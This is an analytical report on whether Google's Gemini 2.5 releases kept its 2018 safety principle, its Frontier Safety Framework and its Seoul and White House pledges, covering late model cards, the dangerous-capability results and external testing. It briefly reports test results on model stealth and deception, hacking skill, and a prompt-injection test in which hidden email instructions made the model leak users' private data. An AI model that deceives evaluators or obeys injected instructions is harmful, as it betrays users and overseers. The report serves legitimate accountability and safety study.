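# Google's 2018 AI principle "Be built and tested for safety" and the Gemini releases

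## What the 2018 principle says and how a release can be judged by it

Google's AI Principles are a public statement of how the company means to develop and use artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the first version on 7 June 2018, with seven objectives for AI applications and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The third objective is "Be built and tested for safety". Google has since released a series of Gemini models, the general-purpose AI systems behind its chatbot and many of its other products. In 2025, researchers and British parliamentarians questioned whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. People in the dispute often did not distinguish between whether Google had tested a model, whether it had done so before release, and whether it had published the results.

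The principles came out of a staff protest. According to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*, more than 4,000 employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a military project to develop AI that could assess drone footage, and Google had reportedly agreed not to renew the contract. Pichai wrote in his post for Google that the principles were "not theoretical concepts" but "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". An outsider should be able to tell what would count as failing a concrete standard.

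### Four promises and their qualifiers

The 2018 safety principle is three sentences long and contains four promises that one could, at least in theory, check:

1. Google will "develop and apply strong safety and security practices", so that its systems do not cause harm that nobody intended.
2. It will design its systems to be "appropriately cautious" and will "seek to develop them in accordance with best practices in AI safety research".
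3. "In appropriate cases", it will test AI technologies in constrained environments.
4. It will monitor their operation after deployment, again "in appropriate cases", since the phrase opens the sentence and covers both halves of it.

Testing and monitoring are the easiest commitments to check, because each either happened or did not. But the principle calls for them only in "appropriate cases", which Google never listed. Google could release a system untested, decide that the case was not an appropriate one, and stay within the wording. That might be reasonable for a small research tool, but it is hard to see what would excuse it for a general-purpose model offered to the whole public. Google can therefore rely on the phrase less for Gemini than it might for other systems.

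Google specified that monitoring happens "after deployment" but did not say when testing happens. A reader can reasonably infer that testing should come before release, because the sentence mentions it first and there is little point in testing a model in a constrained environment once anyone can use it.

The promises about practice and design are much weaker. "Seek to" commits Google only to trying to follow best practice, so it could fall short and still keep the promise. Google doesn't define how much caution counts as "appropriately cautious." Because it promised to "continue" its strong practices, it could argue that it kept that promise by changing nothing. The heading, "Be built and tested for safety," has none of these qualifications, so it reads as a firmer commitment than the text below it. Google was also firmer elsewhere in the same post, where it said it "will not design or deploy"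 AI in the four excluded areas, but it promised only to assess applications "in view of" the seven objectives.

Critics noticed the loose wording at once. The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) found "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants". Its comment on the safety principle, however, questioned Google's sincerity rather than the wording. Google claimed to worry about unintended results, yet seemed to see no such risk in helping the military process drone images through Maven. The Conversation's *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* asked who decides what is "appropriate" and on what basis. It was criticizing the objective on human control, but the safety principle uses the same word twice.

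The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was friendlier in *How Good Are Google's New AI Ethics Principles* (2018). It called the principles "well thought-out and promising" on many fronts and recommended that other technology companies consider something similar. But it worried that Google had not committed to independent and transparent review, which left the public to rely on the company's "internal, secret processes". Bloomberg's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) made the same complaint more sharply, saying that without independent oversight, Google was putting a new spin on its old motto, "Don't be evil". This objection has lasted better than the others because it does not depend on bad faith, since a company could keep all four promises and still have no way of showing it.

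### Publication and outside testers

None of the three sentences commits Google to publishing its test results or to involving anyone outside the company in the tests. If Google tested a model thoroughly in private and then released it without reporting the findings, it would have kept the 2018 safety principle as written.

The principle still arguably implies publication, because Google tied itself to best practice in AI safety research, and best practice changes. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper that Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors presented in 2019, proposed model cards, which are documents published with an AI model that describe its uses, limits and test results. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) lists the paper among the company's own research and describes model cards as a framework for "transparent reporting". It is hard for Google to argue that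 model cards fall outside best practice when its researchers proposed them and the company counted them as progress under its principles. Google has since made them routine, and its *Progress Report* (2026) includes published model cards, alongside expert reviews, as part of how the company launches a model.

The text more strongly supports the view, though, that the safety principle does not require public reporting. The phrase about best practice is qualified by "seek to" and covers how Google develops its systems, which is a different activity from reporting to the public. Google made an explicit promise to publish under its sixth objective, on scientific excellence, but that promise covers "educational materials, best practices, and research", not test results for its products. The 2019 update also supports this reading. It lists model cards under fairness tools and restates the safety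 principle in a single line that covers caution, best practice, constrained testing and monitoring "as appropriate", with nothing added about reporting.

So anyone who wants to hold Google to publishing its test results needs to cite another promise, such as the pledges it later made to governments. A missing model card leaves outsiders without the evidence they would need to find out whether Google ran the tests, but it isn't evidence that Google skipped them.

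### From internal reviews to the Frontier Safety Framework

Google first applied the principles through internal review. Six months after Pichai's post, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, reported that more than 100 reviews were complete, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. Some had led Google to modify research on visual speech recognition or to hold off on selling general-purpose facial recognition. By the 2019 update, Google put the number of projects in the hundreds. A "responsible innovation team" did the daily work, senior experts from across the parent company, Alphabet, advised case by case, and top executives handled the hardest questions. Google's one-page outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares the method to case law, since reviewers apply precedents and can set new ones. They consult outside advisers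 "if necessary".

For example, one of the three cases in the 2019 update concerned a research group's paper on a text-to-speech system that could adapt to a new voice with little extra data. Reviewers worried that people might use the system to fake voices or get past voice-activated security. They judged the danger limited because arbitrary recordings from the internet were not good enough to train the system and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. Google published the paper but decided not to release the models.

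This looks like sensible reasoning about uses and harms, but it falls some way short of a testing programme in which the developer sets the failing mark in advance. The public has only Google's account of it, and only for three cases that Google picked out of hundreds. Google announced an external advisory council and then abandoned it, conceding that it had not consulted enough on what expertise the council needed or what its role would be.

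Google set criteria for failing a safety test in May 2024, when Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, published the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) linked the framework directly to the AI Principles, stating that measures of this kind "will ensure our practices continue to meet these commitments". For severe risks, the framework is the closest thing to Google's own interpretation of "tested for safety".

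Its central idea is the critical capability level, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. To set one, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum capabilities it would need. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, for example, a model reaches one of the biosecurity levels if it can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with "early warning evaluations", which are meant to alert it before a model reaches a threshold.

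In the first version, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure combining model size, data and algorithmic progress, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols such as more precise tests. It promised only to "explore" how to involve independent third parties in testing.

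Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) came out on 4 February and was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro was released. It replaced the testing intervals with an intention to evaluate the most powerful models "regularly". It also made wider use of the safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks from a model to an appropriate level. The first version had attached the safety case to one of the higher levels of deployment safeguards, while version 2.0 applied it to every critical capability level for misuse. If a model reaches a critical capability level, a corporate governance body has to find the safety case adequate before "general availability", which a footnote defines as public deployment for production use, without significant restrictions on users or uses. A release that Google labels experimental or a preview arguably falls outside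 this definition, however many people can use it. A model below every threshold needs no safety case. Under the framework, Google DeepMind "may" bring in external evaluators.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), released that September, narrowed the gap for previews. It provides for a risk assessment for a new frontier model's first external deployment, and the review of any safety case now comes before external deployments in general. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) explicitly places the assessment "prior to" that first deployment, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. It also adds a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels.

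The framework's provisions on publication have barely changed. When version 2.0 came out, Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) stated an aim to share information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Versions 3.0 and 3.1 keep that condition and add only that the company may consider telling other outside organisations. Neither version commits the company to publishing test results. Google DeepMind does publish them, and its *Frontier safety* page links to its safety reports and model cards, but it could stop more easily than if the framework required publication. One outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the 2026 changes but still found that the framework "relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". EFF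 had made much the same criticism of the principles eight years earlier.

### The rewrite of February 2025

Google also replaced the principles on the day it published version 2.0 of the framework. The safety wording had not changed until then, and a 2024 copy of Google's *AI Principles* has the same three sentences as Pichai's post. In *Responsible AI*, which announced the change, Google explained that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7 and other bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also cited global competition for leadership in AI and its belief that democracies should lead.

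The new text of Google's *AI Principles* replaces the seven objectives with three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It drops the list of applications that Google would not pursue. The safety objective is replaced by one bullet point under the tenet on responsibility, which commits Google to "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to reduce unintended or harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias.

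The new wording is firmer than the old in one respect, because it drops "in appropriate cases" and "seek to". It is thinner in others, because Google no longer mentions constrained environments or cautious design and has dropped best practice in safety research, the only standard that came from outside the company. Google now mentions investing in "industry-leading approaches" to safety research and "sharing our learnings with the ecosystem". The second phrase is the closest that the safety passages of either text come to mentioning publication, and a company could satisfy it by publishing a research paper while withholding a particular model's test results.

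Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks after it rewrote its AI principles. Strictly speaking, Google could not break the 2018 safety principle with that model or any later one, because it had already withdrawn the text, and Pichai had warned in 2018 that the company would adapt its approach as it learned. The old wording is still a useful standard for these models because Google presented the rewrite as an update, did not disown the earlier principles, and kept testing and monitoring in the new version. Releasing a Gemini model untested would fall short of both versions. Testing one in an environment that was not properly constrained, or falling behind best practice in safety research, would clearly fall short only of the 2018 wording. In that case, it would be fair to say that Google had lowered its standard since 2018, but not that it had broken a promise still in force.

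## Gemini 2.5 Pro: the release and the safety documents that followed

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". In *Gemini 2.5*, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2025), called it the company's most intelligent model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". VentureBeat reported that it was first available through Google AI Studio, a tool for developers, and to Gemini Advanced subscribers. Google made it available to all Gemini users before the end of March, according to the company's *The latest AI news we announced in March*. TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. At that point, Google had still not published a safety document for the model.

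| Date (2025) | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the experimental version without a model card |
| By 31 March | 6 at most | Google opens the model to all Gemini users |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card, without dangerous capability results |
| 28 April | 34 | Longer model card, with those results |
| 9 May | 45 | Updated card, covering a new preview version dated 6 May |
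| 17 June | 84 | General availability and the technical report |

Press accounts disagree about the length of the first model card. The Fortune article *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes it as six pages long, while TIME counted eight. A third-party copy of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, has a cover and seven numbered pages, so TIME's count is right if the cover is included.

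The technical report also has more than one date. Google's copy is dated 17 June, the day Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) announced general availability in *Gemini 2.5*. Google posted the report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), to a preprint server on 7 July and had posted a sixth version there by 19 December. The June date is the one that matters for judging how long the public waited.

### What the first card contained

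Most of the first card covers training data, hardware and benchmark scores. The safety section is about two pages long and lists the kinds of test Google used, including red teaming, in which people or other AI models try to provoke bad behaviour, and "assurance evaluations", which staff outside the development team carry out to inform the release decision. An internal body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed the evidence and made that decision.

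The only figures came from automated tests. Compared with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, the new model broke Google's content rules less often, by 3.6 percentage points for text, 2.1 across languages and 4.2 for questions about images. Google did not give the underlying rates, so readers could not tell how often the new model still broke the rules. Google also included no red-teaming results. It said the main safety limitations were refusing too many harmless requests and sounding "preachy".

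The card had no dangerous capability results either. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) says critics also complained that the card did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. The third-party copy does mention it, in one line that lists evaluations under the framework among the tests. The card Google published a day earlier for Gemini 2.0 Flash has the same line, which makes it less likely that Google added the line after publication. The fairer complaint is that Google named the tests but withheld the results, saying that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

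### The results by risk area

Google published the results on 28 April, twelve days after the first card. The 9 May edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports them for the March model, with some corrections. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), reports results for versions up to the final one. In both documents, Google concluded that the model had reached none of the framework's critical capability levels.

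| Risk area | March version, in the May card | Technical report, June |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Detailed knowledge, but no consistent help through the hardest steps | Same finding |
| Hacking (newer set of 48 challenges) | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium, 4 of 12 hard | Solved 7 of 8 easy, 14 of 28 medium, 6 of 12 hard |
| Automating AI research | Average score of 0.73, where 1 matches a good human-written solution | Best attempts scored 50% to 125% of the best expert solutions |
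| Deception | Solved 2 of 5 stealth and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges | Same results, from the March version |

Hacking was the only area in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an "alert threshold", which Google sets well below each critical capability level. The threshold was for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it can help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their cost by at least 90%. Google thought a revised model might reach that level "in the next few months". It responded by planning to test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

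In these tests, the model has to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. The newer challenges cover skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection, and Google rates the hard ones at the level of an experienced security professional. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of these hard challenges, which Google called "surprisingly high aptitude". The comparison with earlier models slightly favors Gemini 2.5 Pro, because a challenge counted as solved if one attempt succeeded, and it had 30 to 50 attempts at each while the others had 10 to 30. On an older set of hard challenges, it solved only one of 13.

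The conclusion about weapons depends more on judgement. Experts asked the model open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats and found some answers "technically precise and potentially actionable". They concluded that it could not reliably guide someone through every difficult step, but Google did not publish a pass mark. Google also did not run its own open-ended assessment of chemical risks, leaving that to external testers.

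The May card's figures on AI research are hard to reconcile. The results table has the average score of 0.73, which Google had recalculated using the method of METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, but the accompanying text still puts the model's average at roughly 10% to 30% of human expert performance. For one of the two critical capability levels in this area, Google answered only "likely no" because it had no dedicated test.

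The technical report included much that was in neither card. In automated red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced dangerous content 24.3% of the time, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google also tested whether an attacker could hide instructions in an email and make the model leak a user's private information. The most effective of three attack methods worked in 63.8% of scenarios, down from 99.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The improvement is large, but this is still a serious weakness in a model meant to act on people's behalf.

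Google also described its external testing in more detail. Independent groups, which it did not name, had several weeks with the 6 May preview version and chose their own methods. They did not test the final version, and their work came too late to inform the decision to release the model in March. According to TIME, UK AISI also received the model only after its release.

### Earlier models and Gemini 2.5 Flash

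The delay was part of a longer gap in reporting. According to Gülen, Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published dangerous capability results in June 2024, for a model announced that February. The next results came about ten months later.

Google released the Gemini 2.0 family during that gap. It published the *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) on 15 April, about four months after the family first appeared and one day before the first card for 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available by then, so the card was not late because the model was still experimental. The card mentions evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework but does not include their results, and Google again promised separate reports "at regular cadences".

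Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller sibling of 2.5 Pro, raises a different concern. Google released a preview in April without a report, and a spokesperson told reporters that one was "coming soon". When the figures came, they showed that the model broke Google's content rules more often than its predecessor. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), in its June edition, has these changes, in percentage points:

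| Rule-breaking compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash | April preview | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Several languages | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| Questions about images | +9.6 | +12.9 |

The final version did worse than the preview on all three. Google attributed this to training the model to follow instructions more closely and refuse less, and the score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Staff who reviewed the flagged answers found that most were false alarms or "not egregious", and that the real failures were mainly sexual or hateful material in creative writing. Google also reported that the model's safety was similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash in separate assurance evaluations.

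This is plausible, since a model that refuses less will tend to break more rules on an automated count. But outsiders cannot check it, because Google did not publish the flagged answers or say how many were false alarms. For dangerous capabilities, Google relied on its tests of 2.5 Pro, reasoning that a weaker model was unlikely to reach a level that the stronger one had not. At the time of the technical report, Google had not had any Flash model tested externally.

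### The criticism of April 2025 and Google's replies

Google first defended the release by saying it had tested the model beforehand. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the testing included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that no model card had appeared.

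Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, suggested two explanations for the late and thin card. Perhaps Google "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release and still had not. Or it might have finished but adopted a new policy of withholding results until all Google users had the model.

The first explanation is probably wrong as a claim about all of Google's testing. Google stated that it had finished the development and assurance evaluations, and nothing in the later documents contradicts this. It is less certain that Google finished the dangerous capability tests before release, since the spokesperson's statement did not mention them. The best evidence that it did is the first card, where Google listed them among evaluations "held prior to release". But by 9 May, Google had removed the words "prior to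 release" and moved these tests to a separate sentence.

In the May card, Google wrote that after testing Gemini 2.0 it had been confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably stay below the critical capability levels. This suggests that Google may have based its decision to release Gemini 2.5 partly on tests of the older model. But the statement may only describe how the alert thresholds work, and the change of wording could be ordinary editing. Google gave no dates for the tests, so Bankston's suspicion about the most important ones remains unresolved.

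His second explanation is close to Google's own. On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no card because it was an experimental release. According to TIME's summary of her reasoning, Google would release such models in a limited way, improve them using feedback, and publish a card at the production launch with the results of tests it had already run.

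Google's actions fit neither version. All Gemini users had the model by the end of March, so a policy of publishing once they all had it would have required Google to publish then. Google published the dangerous capability results 50 days before general availability, so it did not wait for the production launch either. A release to hundreds of millions of people was also hardly limited. Google used the labels loosely too. The first card is for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but its scores come from the experimental model of 25 March, and Google later changed the name in the card to match.

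Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that Google had published too little information, and weeks late, for outsiders to verify whether it was keeping its public safety commitments. He was right about the first card, whatever Google's motives. The later documents addressed much of his criticism on what Google had tested and found, but not on when. Woodside's complaint about infrequent reporting also holds up, although Google did better with the 6 May preview, updating the card within three days. The update included new results on content rules and child safety. For dangerous capabilities, Google reran only some of the hacking tests and relied on the March results for the other risk areas.

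Comparing the release with other industries, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would accept a company rushing a car or a plane to market and looking into its safety later. The comparison is a good argument for openness, but it also implies that Google had put off the safety work itself. The evidence shows only that Google may have put off some of the tests.

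After the first card came out, Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google was referring to pledges it made to governments in 2023 and 2024, which directly address publication. Because the 2018 safety principle does not directly address publication, the release has to be judged separately against the principle's four promises.

### The release against the four promises

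The documents provide good support for Google's promise of strong safety and security practices. Google used several kinds of tests, kept the release tests separate from the development team, and trained the model to resist hidden instructions. But the documents can't show that these practices were strong enough, because nearly all the evidence comes from Google, and its staff decided how serious even the external testers' findings were.

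Google's record on cautious design and best practice is mixed. It was cautious in setting alert thresholds well below the danger level and in accelerating safeguards once the model had reached one of them. It was much less cautious in opening an experimental model to every user within a week. How incautious that was depends on whether the Responsibility and Safety Council had seen the hacking results by 25 March, which Google has not disclosed. The missing model card also fell short of a practice that Google's own researchers had helped to establish.

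Google's case is strongest on testing in constrained environments. It ran the hacking tests on simulated servers and removed five challenges from one set because they needed internet access, which it did not allow for security reasons. It left out two of the AI research tasks for the same reason. It is unclear from the documents whether Google ran these tests before the public had access to the model.

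The safety documents contain least about monitoring after deployment. Google retested parts of the model as it released new versions, but that is different from monitoring how people use it. The safety chapter of the technical report has sections on training, red teaming, privacy and external testing, but none on monitoring. The chapter mentions that Google used "past escalations" to guide its automated red teaming, which suggests that it records problems and learns from them. Google may well have monitored Gemini 2.5 Pro closely, but it published no figures on misuse or incidents that would let others check.

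## The UK parliamentarians' letter and whether Google broke its word

On 29 August, the activist group PauseAI UK published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The signatories accused Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs, of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, voluntary pledges that Google and 15 other companies made at an AI summit in May 2024. PauseAI UK's volunteers had emailed their own MPs to ask for signatures. The list has since grown to 63: 14 members of the House of Commons, 22 of the House of Lords and 27 of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

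The signatories called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that Google had published no safety report on 25 March, that the model card that followed was "minimal", and that Google would not tell journalists whether government bodies such as UK AISI had tested the model. They did not mention the technical report, which had come out ten weeks before the letter and described the outside testers' work without naming the testers.

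The parliamentarians demanded that Google publish a timetable for future safety reports and define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. They also demanded that, for each release, Google name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested the model and give the dates of their tests.

Other companies had done as badly or worse. TIME pointed out that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told the magazine that his group had picked Google, whose DeepMind division has its headquarters in London, because it was close by.

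### Three sets of promises

Google had made similar pledges three times. In July 2023 it signed up to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). That October, according to Nolan and Kahn, it agreed to follow the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The last pledge was the Seoul commitments, from a summit that opened on 21 May 2024, the date of the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, both misdate the summit to February 2024. The Seoul wording below comes from an archived copy, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

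| Pledge | Public reporting | External testing |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Reports for "all new significant model public releases" within scope | Red-teaming of major releases, drawing on "independent domain experts" |
| G7, October 2023 | Transparency reports for all new significant releases | Independent external tests, with testing "in particular before deployment" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Reporting of capabilities and limitations, as a current best practice | External red-teaming, as a current best practice; outside results considered "as appropriate" |

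The parliamentarians relied mainly on two of the eight numbered paragraphs in the Seoul text. Under paragraph I, companies assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying" them. These assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by "independent third-party evaluators" or the company's home government. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain how, "if at all", outside actors such as governments, academics or the public take part in assessing those risks.

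The White House pledges apply only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on common benchmarks, so it could hardly argue that the pledges didn't cover the model.

### Whether a report was due at release

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, questioned the charge in an online discussion soon after the letter appeared. He pointed out that Google had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly, but not on the day of release, and that the same was true of the White House pledge. He was right about the wording, since neither the numbered commitments on reporting nor the G7 code sets a deadline.

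Others replied that people understand a promise to report as a promise to report in time to be useful, which for a public model naturally means the day the public gets it. If Google had meant something looser, it could have promised results within two months. This is a good argument about what Google led people to expect, but it is weaker as proof of a breach, because Google had no written deadline.

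The introduction to the White House document comes closest to requiring companies to publish test results before release. It makes companies responsible for ensuring their products are safe "before introducing them to the public". The next sentence says this means testing them, subjecting them to external testing and "making the results of those assessments public". Read together, the two sentences put publication before release, but Google could fairly answer that it had signed up to the numbered list, not to the introduction.

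Google's plan for later reports is harder to reconcile with the White House pledge than the delay is. A spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that the company would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family", but the pledge covers every significant public release. Shorter model cards could cover the other releases, but only if they include the safety results. The first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most important ones.

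Stein-Perlman also thought a release-day deadline would be a bad rule. He expected it to make companies rush their evaluations and force safety staff to prioritise poorly, so he preferred a deadline one month after release. He added that most of the risk comes from companies' internal use of their models, which makes the public launch an odd moment to choose for transparency. Under his rule, Google's first card was on time and the dangerous capability results were three days late.

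His worry about rushing makes sense if a company still has tests to run, but much less if, as Google maintained, the tests were complete and staff only had to write them up. Paragraph I also calls for a risk assessment before deployment, so a later deadline for the report would not give the company more time to test. One of the letter's defenders told Stein-Perlman that the month's delay mattered mainly because it suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

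### "Experimental" and "deployed"

Google had excused the missing model card by calling the March model experimental. If that release was not a deployment, paragraph I of the Seoul text did not yet require a risk assessment. The text defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deployment".

The parliamentarians answered that a label makes no difference once anyone on the internet can use the model. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory, asked TIME's readers to imagine a carmaker that invited the public to send feedback when the brakes failed.

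They have the stronger argument. The reason to assess risks before deployment is that people can misuse a model once they have it, and an experimental model is as easy to misuse as a finished one. Google's own description of a cautious launch also counts against it. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 18 April, describes internal testing, then release to trusted testers, then "opening up to a small portion of our user base". By that date, Google had already opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to every user.

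The label matters even less for the White House pledge, which calls for reports on significant "public releases", whether or not the company considers them deployments. The month after the letter, Google moved towards the parliamentarians' view in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers a model's first external deployment.

Even if the parliamentarians are right on this point, that alone would not show that Google breached paragraph I. They would also need to show that Google had not assessed the model's risks by 25 March. Google said it had, at least through internal evaluations, and no published evidence contradicts this.

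### External testing before release

Under Paragraph I, companies "should" consider external results, and only "as appropriate", so it does not oblige them to have outsiders test every model before release. PauseAI seems to have recognised this. Its background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of that paragraph.

The parliamentarians would have had a stronger case under the older pledges, which they did not cite. The G7 code lists independent external testing among the measures companies should take and stresses testing before deployment. The White House commitment on red-teaming calls for independent experts on all major public releases within its scope, without the qualifier "as appropriate". But the G7 code is voluntary guidance that companies apply in proportion to the risks, and the White House sentence about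 independent experts gives no date.

Google gave its fullest reply on the day of the letter. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that UK AISI and other third parties had tested Gemini 2.5. These third parties included Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. But Google said that UK AISI had received the model only after 25 March.

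Early access for the institute had been a problem before. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, four major developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to pre-release testing, but three had reportedly still not provided access by April 2024.

One participant in the exchange with Stein-Perlman inferred that if UK AISI had to wait, Google had almost certainly given no other outsider early access either. That does not follow, because a company can hire a private firm while keeping a government body waiting. TIME's account also includes no dates for the work of Apollo Research, Dreadnode or Vaultis.

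Better evidence also suggests that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without any external testing. When Fortune asked in April about testing before release, Google described only internal evaluations, although any outside tests would have helped its case. The first model card did not mention external testing, and the outside groups in the technical report worked on the 6 May preview. However, Google mentioned third-party testers in the 28 April model card, eight days before that preview came out. Those testers may have had the March model after its release, or an early copy of the May version. Google's critics are probably right, but they have not proved their claim.

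The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit grades AI companies, gives more detail on what the testers could do. The institute reports that Google did not respond to the company survey for the July edition but answered the one for December. According to its summary of those answers and the technical report, the longest continuous access any outside group had was between three and five weeks. Testers could send the model prompts with its safety filters switched off, but could not examine its inner workings. Google paid the testers, and its own staff wrote the reports.

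OpenAI gave GPT-5's testers less time, three weeks at most, but more access. They had early versions, the final candidates for launch and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also named the testers, including UK AISI and its American counterpart.

The survey question was about "pre-deployment" testing, and the summary links the outsiders' deepest access to the 6 May preview, when the public had already been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks. If Google regarded this as testing before deployment, it was using the definition that the parliamentarians had objected to, although the institute chose the term and Google may have picked the closest answer. In a separate table from the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai state whether outside tests came before or after broad use of a model inside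 the company. Google's answer is blank, so there is no public answer about internal use, the stage that Stein-Perlman considered the most dangerous.

### The silence about government testers

PauseAI's more serious accusation was that Google "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII by not stating whether governments had taken part in testing, even when reporters asked. In April, Google did not answer Fortune's questions about the British and American institutes. It confirmed UK AISI's role only in August, five months after the release, and did so to a magazine rather than in a safety document.

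Google has two possible defences. Paragraph VIII sets no deadline, so Google could answer late and still comply. The paragraph can also be read as requiring a general account of how outsiders are involved, not a list of names for each model. Google had given such an account in its G7 report, which said that a "government body" had helped to test Gemini 1.5, and the technical report described the outside groups' work on Gemini 2.5.

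The second defence answers the complaint about unnamed private testers quite well, because companies promised to explain "how" outsiders take part, not who they are. It is a weaker defence of Google's silence about governments. Paragraph VIII lists governments as its first example of outsiders, and "if at all" implies that a company should say so when none took part. Google could not plead commercial secrecy either, because paragraph VIII, unlike paragraph VII, has no exception for sensitive commercial information. The general account also made matters worse, since someone who read in April that a government body had tested an earlier Gemini model might well have assumed that one had tested the new model before its release.

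This charge has the best support. Stein-Perlman came round to a similar view after others pointed him to PauseAI's paper. He agreed that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, though he added that he might not care much about those commitments.

The Seoul text defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered, which for Google is the United States. In August, Google told TIME about UK AISI, but TIME's report of its answer mentions no American agency. The British parliamentarians did not pursue this gap in their letter.

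### From pledges to law

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued in April that if companies kept falling short of their own promises, lawmakers would have to write transparency rules that "the companies can't shirk". In August, Miller told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". Later events have supported them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The institute gave Google DeepMind a C.

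Britain has been slow to act. Peter Kyle, who was technology secretary when the letter came out, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. The Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that ministers planned a bill to make the existing voluntary commitments legally binding. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to stay closer to the Trump administration.

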